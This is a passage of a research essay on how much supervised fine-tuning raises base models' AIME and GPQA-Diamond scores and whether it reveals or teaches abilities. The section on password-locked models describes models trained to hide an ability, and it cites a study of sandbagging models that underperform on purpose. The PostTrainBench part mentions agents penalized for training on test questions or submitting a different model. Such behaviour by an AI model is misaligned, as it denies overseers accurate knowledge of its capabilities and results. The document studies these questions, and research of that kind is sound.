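| | Nanbeige4-3B | 62.4 | 49.2 | 94.6 | 56.9 | 40.9 | 38.8 |

AIME scores depend heavily on the fine-tuning dataset. Qwen3-8B-Base scores 29.6%, 35.8% or 47.1% on AIME 2025 depending on which of three datasets it is trained on, a range of 17.5 points, with the same number of examples and the same settings. With the dataset held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beats the 4-billion one by only 4.5 to 5 points on that exam. The 8-billion model's GPQA scores vary less across the three datasets, from 48.9% to 55.3%. The best dataset also depends on the test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts3 gives the highest AIME scores and Ring-Lite gives the highest GPQA score.

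The laboratory had an interest in showing its own model ahead, which could bias the comparison between models. But a gap can be calculated only from the Qwen scores, which the laboratory had no reason to inflate.

Using them that way has two problems. First, the results table lists only "GPQA", though the laboratory's later tests use GPQA-Diamond, so these probably do too. Second, the experiment has no AIME or GPQA scores from before fine-tuning, so the prompted scores have to come from Vollmer's software, which can give quite different results. For example, Qwen3-8B, the finished model that Alibaba made from this base, scores 67.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.0% on GPQA-Diamond in the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, but 52.1% and 53.5% in Vollmer's tests.

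### The measured gaps

Ren and colleagues avoid the second problem by testing each model with the same software before and after SFT. Their main dataset has 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, generated the reasoning traces, and they kept only those with a correct final answer and at most 16,384 tokens. They trained on the data for eight epochs. They averaged scores over ten answers per problem on AIME 2024 and three per question on GPQA-Diamond.

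The first four rows below are theirs. The other six combine Vollmer's prompted scores with the Nanbeige laboratory's post-SFT scores. The AIME figures in those six rows are for the 2025 exam. Scores are in percent, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Base model | SFT examples | AIME, before → after | AIME gap | GPQA, before → after | GPQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20,480 maths traces | 14.7 → 66.0 | 51.3 | 41.8 → 63.4 | 21.6 |
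| Qwen3-8B | 20,480 maths traces | 12.0 → 47.7 | 35.7 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 8.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 20,480 maths traces | 36.3 → 54.7 | 18.4 | 31.6 → 50.2 | 18.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 20,480 maths traces | 0.7 → 39.3 | 38.6 | 8.2 → 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 500,000 from Nemotron | 0.0 → 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.3 → 44.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 500,000 from Ring-Lite | 0.0 → 31.3 | 31.3 | 25.3 → 51.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 500,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 0.0 → 42.1 | 42.1 | 25.3 → 49.6 | 24.3 |
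| Qwen3-8B | 500,000 from Nemotron | 0.0 → 29.6 | 29.6 | 36.4 → 48.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 500,000 from Ring-Lite | 0.0 → 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.4 → 55.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 500,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 0.0 → 47.1 | 47.1 | 36.4 → 55.3 | 18.9 |

The first four rows are more reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with three random seeds, and the final scores had standard deviations of only 1.7 points on AIME and 0.8 on GPQA-Diamond. In another table in their paper, the prompted GPQA-Diamond score is 44.1% instead of 41.8%, which would shrink that gap by about 2 points.

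Even in these rows, some of the gain comes from help with format. The AIME test prompt is worded the same as the one in the training data, so the fine-tuned model was trained on it thousands of times and the base model may never have been. In the last six rows, the AIME gaps may also be too large because Vollmer's protocol gave the base models low scores. If Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12% on AIME 2025 under the other protocol, as it did on AIME 2024, its largest gap would be about 35 points instead of 47.

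### Why the gap is usually larger on AIME

The gap is larger on AIME in eight of the ten rows. Guessing explains a little of the difference, because it leaves less room to improve on GPQA-Diamond than on AIME. With the rough correction for guessing, Qwen3-14B-Base goes from solving 22% of GPQA-Diamond to 51%. That 29-point gain is still far less than its 51-point gain on AIME.

Most of the gain on both exams depends on the long reasoning traces. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 20,480 problems with the exploratory reasoning removed, leaving only the short final solutions. AIME 2024 then rose from 14.7% to 17.0%, almost none of the gain that the full traces gave. GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1% to 48.3%, about a fifth of the full-trace gain. An AIME problem can take many steps, and a model that has learned to explore and check its work can recover from a slip that would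 otherwise ruin the answer. After training on the full traces, the model's average AIME response grew from 3,900 tokens to 16,600.

GPQA-Diamond also needs specialised scientific knowledge, most of which a model cannot derive while working through a long solution. Vollmer's results suggest that post-training adds little factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B scores 4.4% as a base model and 6.4% after Alibaba's full post-training. On AIME 2025, the same two models score 0% and 52.1%. The base and post-trained models were tested in different formats, so the comparison is loose, but the gain on AIME is far larger than the gain on SimpleQA Verified.

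AIME gains more than GPQA-Diamond, but most of its gain appears even without mathematics training data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 programming traces, it reached 60.3% on AIME 2024 and 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 66.0% and 63.4% after training on mathematics traces. The subject of the training data therefore makes some difference on AIME. These results don't establish whether the model already had the ability before fine-tuning.

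The two exceptions in the table have unusual prompted scores. Granite-4.1-8B-Base already scored 36.3% on AIME 2024, so it had less to gain there. Gemma3-27B-Base started at 8.2% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests a format problem. Almost 17 points of its 42-point gain only bring it up to that 25%.

### A short training run can mislead

All of Ren and colleagues' gaps so far come from the end of training. Scores along the way tell a different story, because GPQA-Diamond falls sharply before it rises. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base on the mathematics traces, averaged over the three seeds:

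| Training steps | Passes through the data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Average GPQA-Diamond response, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 13.7% | 42.1% | 1,300 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 39.1% | 40.3% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 9,000 |

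The gap measured on GPQA-Diamond depends on when fine-tuning stops. It is minus 12.5 points after 20 steps, 4.3 points after one full pass through the data, and 21.6 points after eight passes.

The response lengths help explain the dip. By step 20 the model writes more than 20 times as much per science question as it did before training. Its responses average 23,300 tokens and the limit is 32,768, so many probably run out of tokens before they reach an answer. Ren and colleagues found that these early responses keep exploring unproductive paths. Later in training, the responses get shorter and the correct ones contain more checking.

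The dip can be deeper in other models. Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 36.3% to 1.0% on AIME 2024 by step 20, and from 31.6% to 9.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The model needed two full passes through the data to get back above its starting AIME score. An initial dip is common, but Gemma3-27B-Base had none on either test, though its scores went up and down during training.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters too. With a rate five times lower, two passes raised Qwen3-14B-Base to 39.0% on AIME 2024 but left it at 40.1% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below where it started. Someone who saw only that run would conclude that mathematics traces do nothing for science questions. With double the usual learning rate, held constant for 16 passes, scores eventually fell on science and even on mathematics.

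Whether there is a gap at all also depends on the quality of the solutions. One dataset paired the same mathematics problems with short human-written solutions, some of which skipped steps. After eight passes over this dataset, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 14.0% on AIME 2024 and 38.4% on GPQA-Diamond, both a little below its prompted scores.

### From a thousand examples to 35 million

In early 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects each reached about 57% on AIME 2024 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on very little data. s1 used 1,000 reasoning traces and LIMO used 817. To reach that score, s1 also made the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. Both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model that Alibaba had already trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. The results therefore measure what about a thousand traces add to an instruction-tuned model, not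 the elicitation gap of a base model.

Ren and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing the idea on a base model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps in three ways:

| Examples | Passes | Examples per step | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The first two runs processed the same total number of examples, but the one that repeated a small set eight times did much better, so the number of examples alone doesn't describe a recipe well. The third run used eight times as much data as the first but scored only 4.3 points higher on AIME and 3.4 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. For this model, about 2,500 well-chosen examples were enough for most of the gain.

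The Nanbeige laboratory fine-tuned its 3-billion-parameter base model on sets of 500,000 to 35 million examples, keeping the mix of subjects and the quality similar. AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond scores continued to improve substantially as the sets grew, with no clear early plateau. The laboratory says this challenges reports that tens or hundreds of thousands of examples are sufficient.

The results are compatible if the first few thousand examples bring a large jump and later ones bring smaller gains that continue over many more examples. The models also differ greatly in size, and a 3-billion-parameter model may need more examples than one with 14 or 32 billion.

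A model can evidently improve beyond its score after 500,000 SFT examples. Nanbeige4-3B-Base scored between 40.8% and 49.2% on AIME 2025 in the nine-run experiment, while the finished model, Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, scores 85.6%. On GPQA, the base model scored between 53.4% and 57.7% in the experiment, and the finished model scores 82.2% on GPQA-Diamond. But the finished model had distillation and reinforcement learning as well as more SFT, so the extra examples explain only part of the difference. Its SFT, with 35 million examples, also no longer counts as light.

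### When the recipe is poor

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, show how little fine-tuning can add when the recipe is bad. They gave AI agents a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. The agents had to find or make the training data, choose a training method and run everything themselves. The base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Among the tests were AIME 2025 and the main GPQA set, rather than GPQA-Diamond. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a new training agent, gives more recent results on the same benchmark. Averages over the four models:

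| Version of the models | AIME 2025 | GPQA, main set |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no worked examples | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Base, with worked examples | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| Best agent result, March 2026 | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent result, November 2026 | 11.7% | 31.8% |
| Developers' instruction-tuned versions | 29.2% | 36.2% |

A different agent holds the best result on each test. In March, the highest AIME average after ten hours of training was no better than the score from putting worked examples in the prompt. Several agents left the models below 1% on AIME, which is lower than the models scored before the agents trained them. The developers' own post-training, which used far more computation, raised the models' average to 29.2%, so the agents' low scores don't show that the base models had almost no ability in competition mathematics.

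Much of the agents' apparent improvement on GPQA only brings scores back up to the level of guessing. Rank and colleagues tested the base models in a chat format without worked examples, and many answers probably did not match the format required for scoring. When Vollmer instead compared the probabilities the models gave each answer option, three of the same four models scored between 23% and 26% on the main GPQA set. Compared with those scores, the best agent result is a gain of about 7 points instead of 23.

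Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. In one run on a programming test, an agent began training on 203,178 examples and lost almost six hours when the job timed out at 38%. It then had to use only 20,000. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoTrainess* that agents sometimes pack training examples incorrectly or use the wrong conversation format. The dip in scores that Ren and colleagues found may also contribute, since an agent with one processor and ten hours can easily run out of time before scores recover.

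The averages also include penalized runs. A run receives the base model's score if an automatic check finds that the agent trained on test questions or submitted a different model. This pulls the average towards the prompted score even when the training might have worked.

More time can help a better search considerably. In one AIME 2025 comparison in *TrainExplorer*, the new agent's best score rose from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten, while two other agents did not improve in the second five hours. These are the highest scores from repeated tests on 30 problems, so they are probably somewhat too high, but picking the highest scores is unlikely to account for a 20-point rise.

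## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning on 20,480 reasoning traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 66.0%. The model may already have had the mathematical ability after pretraining, in which case fine-tuning only got it to use that ability by writing long solutions. Or the traces may have taught it new methods. Both explanations fit the two scores equally well, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

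Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it also depends on what counts as having an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not contain a French–English dictionary. Similarly, SFT examples can tell the model what kind of response to give, or they can supply the content.

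Lambert argues in his Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training reveals abilities the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams keep the same chassis and engine but get much faster by improving everything else. The LIMA paper proposed an earlier version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style of response to use. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because post-training can change how a model reasons as well as how it sounds.

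The main counterargument is that large SFT datasets keep helping. Scores rose with up to 14.3 million examples in the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, and the Nanbeige laboratory saw gains with up to 35 million examples. Lambert answers that most of the gain comes early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems beats SFT on millions. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to tell when a skill is new.

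### Training only a few parameters

If SFT only has to bring out something that already exists, a tiny change to the model should be enough. Storing new methods should take more room. Researchers can test this by freezing almost all of a model's parameters and training the rest. The fraction of the gap that n trained parameters recover is

$$F(n) = \frac{s(n) - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

where s₀ is the prompted score, s(n) is the score after training n parameters, and s_full is the score after training all of them. If full fine-tuning takes a model from 20% to 60% and a small update takes it to 40%, F is 50%.

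In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and co-authors trained parameters that they picked at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to 50% of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the results. With the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$F(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^{b}}$$

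where n₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and b sets the steepness. For illustration, with n₅₀ = 50 and b = 0.56, the curve gives 29% at 10 parameters, 84% at 1,000 and 95% at 10,000. Most of the gain comes from a change to about a millionth of a large model.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from 2024. They trained it on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, in two ways:

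| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so the model must have had the method already.

The table also shows a weakness of the test. The model and its starting ability are the same in both columns, yet SFT needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT has to fit every token of a given solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. A large SFT update may therefore contain mostly the teacher's phrasing, and its size is a poor measure of how much mathematics the model learned.

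The starting score is uncertain as well. In a second experiment, which takes its baselines from another research group, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Small updates also did less well on some harder tests. On AIME 2024, training 196 parameters raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 13.3% to 20.0%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 40.0%. The small update achieved a quarter of the full gain, but this fraction is very imprecise because the test has only 30 problems.

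Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained a single vector per layer, which the model adds to its internal state for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, reached 74.5%. On one model, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA add-on had 9.2 million. Even a small update can store something new, but these vectors are the same for every question, so the frozen model has to compute whatever makes one answer differ from another. This supports the view that fine-tuning reveals an ability.

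But Gröger and colleagues also trained models on arbitrary rules, such as a table that assigns an answer to each word. Pretraining could not have supplied that table, and the vectors learned it as well as LoRA did. They conclude that the base model can already use a table and that training supplies its contents. They propose counting an ability as already present if a constant vector is enough on inputs that never appeared in training. This test rules out memorised answers but not a short new method, which would also work on new inputs.

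*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) treats the difference between revealing an ability and teaching it as a matter of degree. It defines a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score using the model. Programs of a few kilobytes can adapt pretrained models to do well at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. At intermediate checkpoints, strong performance often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach an ability, and anyone separating revealing from teaching would have to choose a cutoff length.

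### How much information the examples supply

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model takes from its training data instead of counting the parameters that store it. If the model gives the right answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a confident right answer costs almost nothing. The tester records the cost of each example just before the model trains on it, and subtracts the average cost of a new example for the finished model. The sum of these differences is the excess description length (EDL):

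$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose three models train on 1,000 four-option questions, and all start by guessing:

| What happens | Cost per answer during training | Total cost | 1,000 × final cost | EDL |
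|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model soon sees what the task is | 2 bits for 10 examples, then 0.5 | 515 | 500 | 15 bits |
| The model learns the subject gradually | Falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.5 | 1,250 | 500 | 750 bits |
| The answers are random | 2 bits throughout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 bits |

The first two models begin and end at the same level, so their scores before and after training would look alike, even though the second took in 50 times as much information as the first. The third may memorise its training answers, but memorising them doesn't help it answer new questions, so its EDL is zero.

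Revealing an ability and teaching one should also look different as the training set grows. When SFT reveals an ability, each additional example supplies less information than the one before, but when it teaches one, the information per example can rise at first, because the model may not generalise until the examples have covered most parts of the task.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models and finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. The best evidence that the measure can distinguish revealing from teaching comes from an intervention that Donoway and colleagues describe. The researchers first taught some models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, so they knew which models had it. That training cut the information the models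 later needed for a task using the skill by a factor of 10 to 100.

Excess description length (EDL) includes what a model learns about format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. Reasoning traces are harder to handle this way, because nearly everything the model learns from them is in the working. For 2,500 traces of 10,000 tokens each (25 million tokens), an average excess of only 0.01 bits per token gives an EDL of 250,000 bits, and most of that could come from learning the teacher's phrasing. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and a high EDL shows that predictions improved but not how.

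### Sampling the base model many times

If a base model sometimes solves a problem, SFT that makes it solve the problem regularly has mainly made a right answer more likely. Pass@k measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k samples. Olmo-3-7B, for example, scored 42% on MATH-500 with one sample and 94% with sixteen. The LessWrong article *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes the best-known version of this argument, which concerns reinforcement learning. Base models caught up with their post-trained versions as the number of samples grew from 1 to 256.

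The trouble is that guesses succeed too. A model that does nothing but guess has these pass@k scores:

| Samples per question | GPQA-Diamond, four options | AIME, 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 100% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 64% |

On GPQA-Diamond, pass@k is almost useless beyond a few samples, since a model that knows no science can get 90% with eight samples by guessing. AIME is much safer, but guessing can still inflate its scores if k is large enough. Models also guess better than chance, because they can often estimate roughly how large an answer should be. A language model sampled at full temperature gives every possible text some probability, so any model would solve every problem with enough samples, and pass@k would no longer show which abilities a model has.

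A majority vote is a stricter test. The right answer has to be more common than any other, which happens only a quarter of the time if a model guesses evenly among four options, however many samples it gives. Voting also seems to account for a result from *Neural Thickets* (2026). Random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model often made it better at a particular task, and keeping the best of the changed models and combining their answers by majority vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. This suggested that task experts lie close to the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, then froze the weights and varied the model's answers by adding a random bias to its output scores. With selection and voting as before, this matched or exceeded the earlier gains on most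 reasoning tasks, so the unchanged model could evidently already produce the right answers.

The evidence on AIME is less favourable to the view that fine-tuning reveals an existing ability. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Before training, the model solved 10 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 at least once in eight attempts. After SFT on 20,000 traces, it solved an average of 63.8%, or about 19 problems, in a single attempt, which is more than it had solved in eight attempts before training.

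However, eight attempts are often too few to show that a model can solve a problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and a 92% chance in 256. The untrained model also wrote short solutions, so its low pass@8 may reflect its approach more than its ability.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Nobody knows the true ability that SFT is supposed to reveal in an ordinary base model. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned it without the password and checked how much of the ability came back.

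The models had 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one-letter answers carry little information and are easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one area also restored performance in others, even when each area had its own password.

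Training on more demonstrations didn't make up for poor ones. After training on solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model was better than Llama-7B but still below its own hidden level. On explaining bugs, even good demonstrations didn't bring it up to that level, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. So SFT can fail to reveal an ability that a model certainly has.

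A base model needs more than one demonstration to reach its best AIME score. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, got most of its gain from about 2,500 traces. This might mean the traces taught it something.

It might also mean that locked models are unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the good behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, so it was probably easier to recover than an ability learned in pretraining would be. When they hid the ability during a small model's original training, on a toy task, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also suggests that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

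### Which problems become solvable

An average score hides which problems a model has learned to solve. Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four levels of difficulty and varied the number of traces. Scores are in percent, averaged over at least eight attempts per problem:

| SFT traces | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
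| 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

On the medium problems, fine-tuning seems to reveal an ability the model already has. Scores on them rise from 14% to 93% with 1,000 traces, and the subject of the traces makes little difference. A thousand traces on calculus alone, which AIME problems rarely need, raised the overall score to 51.0%, and a thousand on geometry raised it to 58.6%. The calculus traces did not teach the specific mathematics of the exam, but they may have taught a general habit that the model lacked, such as checking each step.

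On the hard problems, progress is slower. A public model fine-tuned from the same starting point on about a million traces gets 65% of them right. Sun and colleagues put the difficulty down to long chains of steps, each of which can go wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances for the steps:

$$P = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_m$$

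When one geometry problem was split into four parts, LIMO, the model fine-tuned on 817 traces, solved the parts 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. The product of these rates is 19%, and LIMO solved the full problem in one of eight attempts (12.5%).

A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it solves the problem 82% of the time. SFT that raises per-step accuracy this much teaches no new step, yet the model now usually solves a problem it used to usually fail. Whether SFT revealed an ability or taught one therefore depends partly on how we define "ability".

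The difficulty levels are also partly circular. The researchers sorted the problems by how well models did on them. A medium problem is one that a model with small-scale SFT solves more than half the time, so small-scale SFT was certain to do well at that level. The size of the jump and the small effect of the subject are more informative, because the sorting did not guarantee them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also already been through post-training, so some of the ability the traces revealed may have come from there instead of from pretraining.

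### Ten examples, right or wrong

If SFT taught mathematics, wrong solutions should teach it badly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 base model specialised in mathematics, on only ten examples, which they spoiled in various ways. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
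| None | 37.8% |
| Step-by-step solutions with right answers | 64.0% |
| Step-by-step solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with their steps disrupted | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Solutions to other problems | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, and making their answers wrong lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Repeating the experiment with other sets of ten examples gave similar scores. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports a related result for prompts, where worked examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement that base models got from many examples with correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so that part of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it has been given.

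Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches format and that the gains don't reflect genuine reasoning. The claim about format depends on a broad meaning of the word, which in their paper includes the whole step-by-step solution. A model that writes out its steps does more computation than one that answers at once, so the higher score reflects real problem-solving. The experiment is good evidence that the model had this ability before SFT, but it does little to show that the ability is an illusion.

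The size of the gain is also in doubt. On College Math, one of the five tests, the model's score before fine-tuning is 21.6% in one of the paper's tables and 37.5% in another. Its score after fine-tuning is 47.9%, so the gain is either about 26 points or about 10.

The result may not carry over to AIME, which the researchers left out because it has so few problems. Ren and colleagues found that on AIME, short solutions gave Qwen3-14B-Base almost none of the gain that full traces did.

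### What the teacher adds, and what training takes away

A reasoning trace records a stronger model's choices about how to solve a problem, so some of the gain from SFT may come from that model. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare their fine-tuned models' solutions to the medium problems with DeepSeek-R1's. About half used almost the same strategy as R1, and the rest were mostly similar, regardless of which branch of mathematics the model had trained on. The models may have learned these strategies from R1, or they may have already favoured them before fine-tuning. The choice of teacher also affected the gain, as 1,000 traces from a Gemini model improved results on the medium problems less than R1's traces did.

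A stronger teacher isn't always better. In their ten-example experiments, Yang and colleagues found that a teacher's stylistic fit with the student mattered more than its scores. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers trained several models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests. Scores on MMLU and instruction following mostly held up. Scores on MATH-500 and olympiad problems often fell, sometimes by a lot, and they fell for Qwen models even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

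The article's explanation is that the student adopts a reasoning style it isn't good at using. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its mathematics score. Those replies were unrelated to the tests, so the first round of SFT had only hidden the ability, not removed it. The students were finished models that had learned to reason in their own style. A base model has no such settled style and may lose less, though the dips Ren and colleagues saw early in training show that base models can lose a lot temporarily.

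These damaged models also test the pass@k argument, because they still had most of their ability. After a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had trained on replies from a small Llama model, the researchers gave it up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. The gap to the undamaged model narrowed with more attempts but did not close. A low pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

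SFT can also hide an ability in simpler ways. Training on the 100 traces or on the ten examples with only final answers left models well below their starting scores. In the second case, this was presumably because the model learned to skip the working.

### What a post-SFT score estimates

Let A be the score a base model would get under the best reasonable prompt. A given SFT recipe fails to bring out some of this ability, worth m points, and teaches the model something new, worth t points. Then

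$$\text{post-SFT score} = A - m + t$$

A score of 60% could come from a model with A = 75, m = 20 and t = 5, or from one with A = 35, m = 5 and t = 30. The score can therefore underestimate or overestimate what the base model could do. It can be too low because m can be large, as it was for the locked models with weak demonstrations, and too high because t can be large, especially with many traces from a strong teacher or with contaminated data.

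For the first thousand or so examples, teaching probably accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Training on wrong answers or off-topic traces produces large improvements, as do updates of only a few bytes, and none of these could teach a model much of the mathematics on the test. The evidence that fine-tuning mostly reveals existing ability is weaker for gains that need tens of thousands of long traces. It is weaker still for GPQA-Diamond, where guessing makes pass@k unreliable and most of these experiments were not run.

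## Is the gap the same for small and large models?

Suppose light SFT added 30 points to every base model's score. A small model with a prompted score of 10% and a large one with 20% would rise to 40% and 50%. Skipping SFT would make both look weaker than they are, but it would leave the 10-point difference between them intact. If SFT instead added 10 points to the small model and 40 to the large one, the difference would grow to 40 points, and the prompted scores would hide most of it. In general,

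$$D_{\text{post}} = D_{\text{prompted}} + (G_{\text{large}} - G_{\text{small}})$$

where D is the large model's score minus the small model's, and G is each model's elicitation gap. Prompted scores give a fair picture of the difference only if the term in brackets is close to zero.

Equal gaps in points are not quite equal improvements, because scores can't exceed 100%. Rises from 5% to 15% and from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3.4 and the second by 1.5.

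### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

The largest contrast between model sizes comes from *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, listed at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance with 29 traces. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved, meaning they got better at predicting text kept out of training.

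Perhaps the large model did better only because it had more parameters to adjust. To check this, the researchers trained it with a rank-1 LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two trained vectors:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, and the rank-1 version adjusts 10,000. Across the whole 32-billion-parameter model, the rank-1 version trains about 10 million parameters, or 0.03% of the total. Full fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would adjust 150 times as many. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially, so its advantage must come from what the frozen weights can already do.

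These are instruction-tuned models, not base models, so the result doesn't measure the elicitation gap directly. The result also depends on the training recipe. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the same 32-billion-parameter model got worse on AIME 2024 after training on 100 traces and needed 500 for a large gain. The small models in the 29-trace experiment may have been in a similar dip that more training would have reversed.

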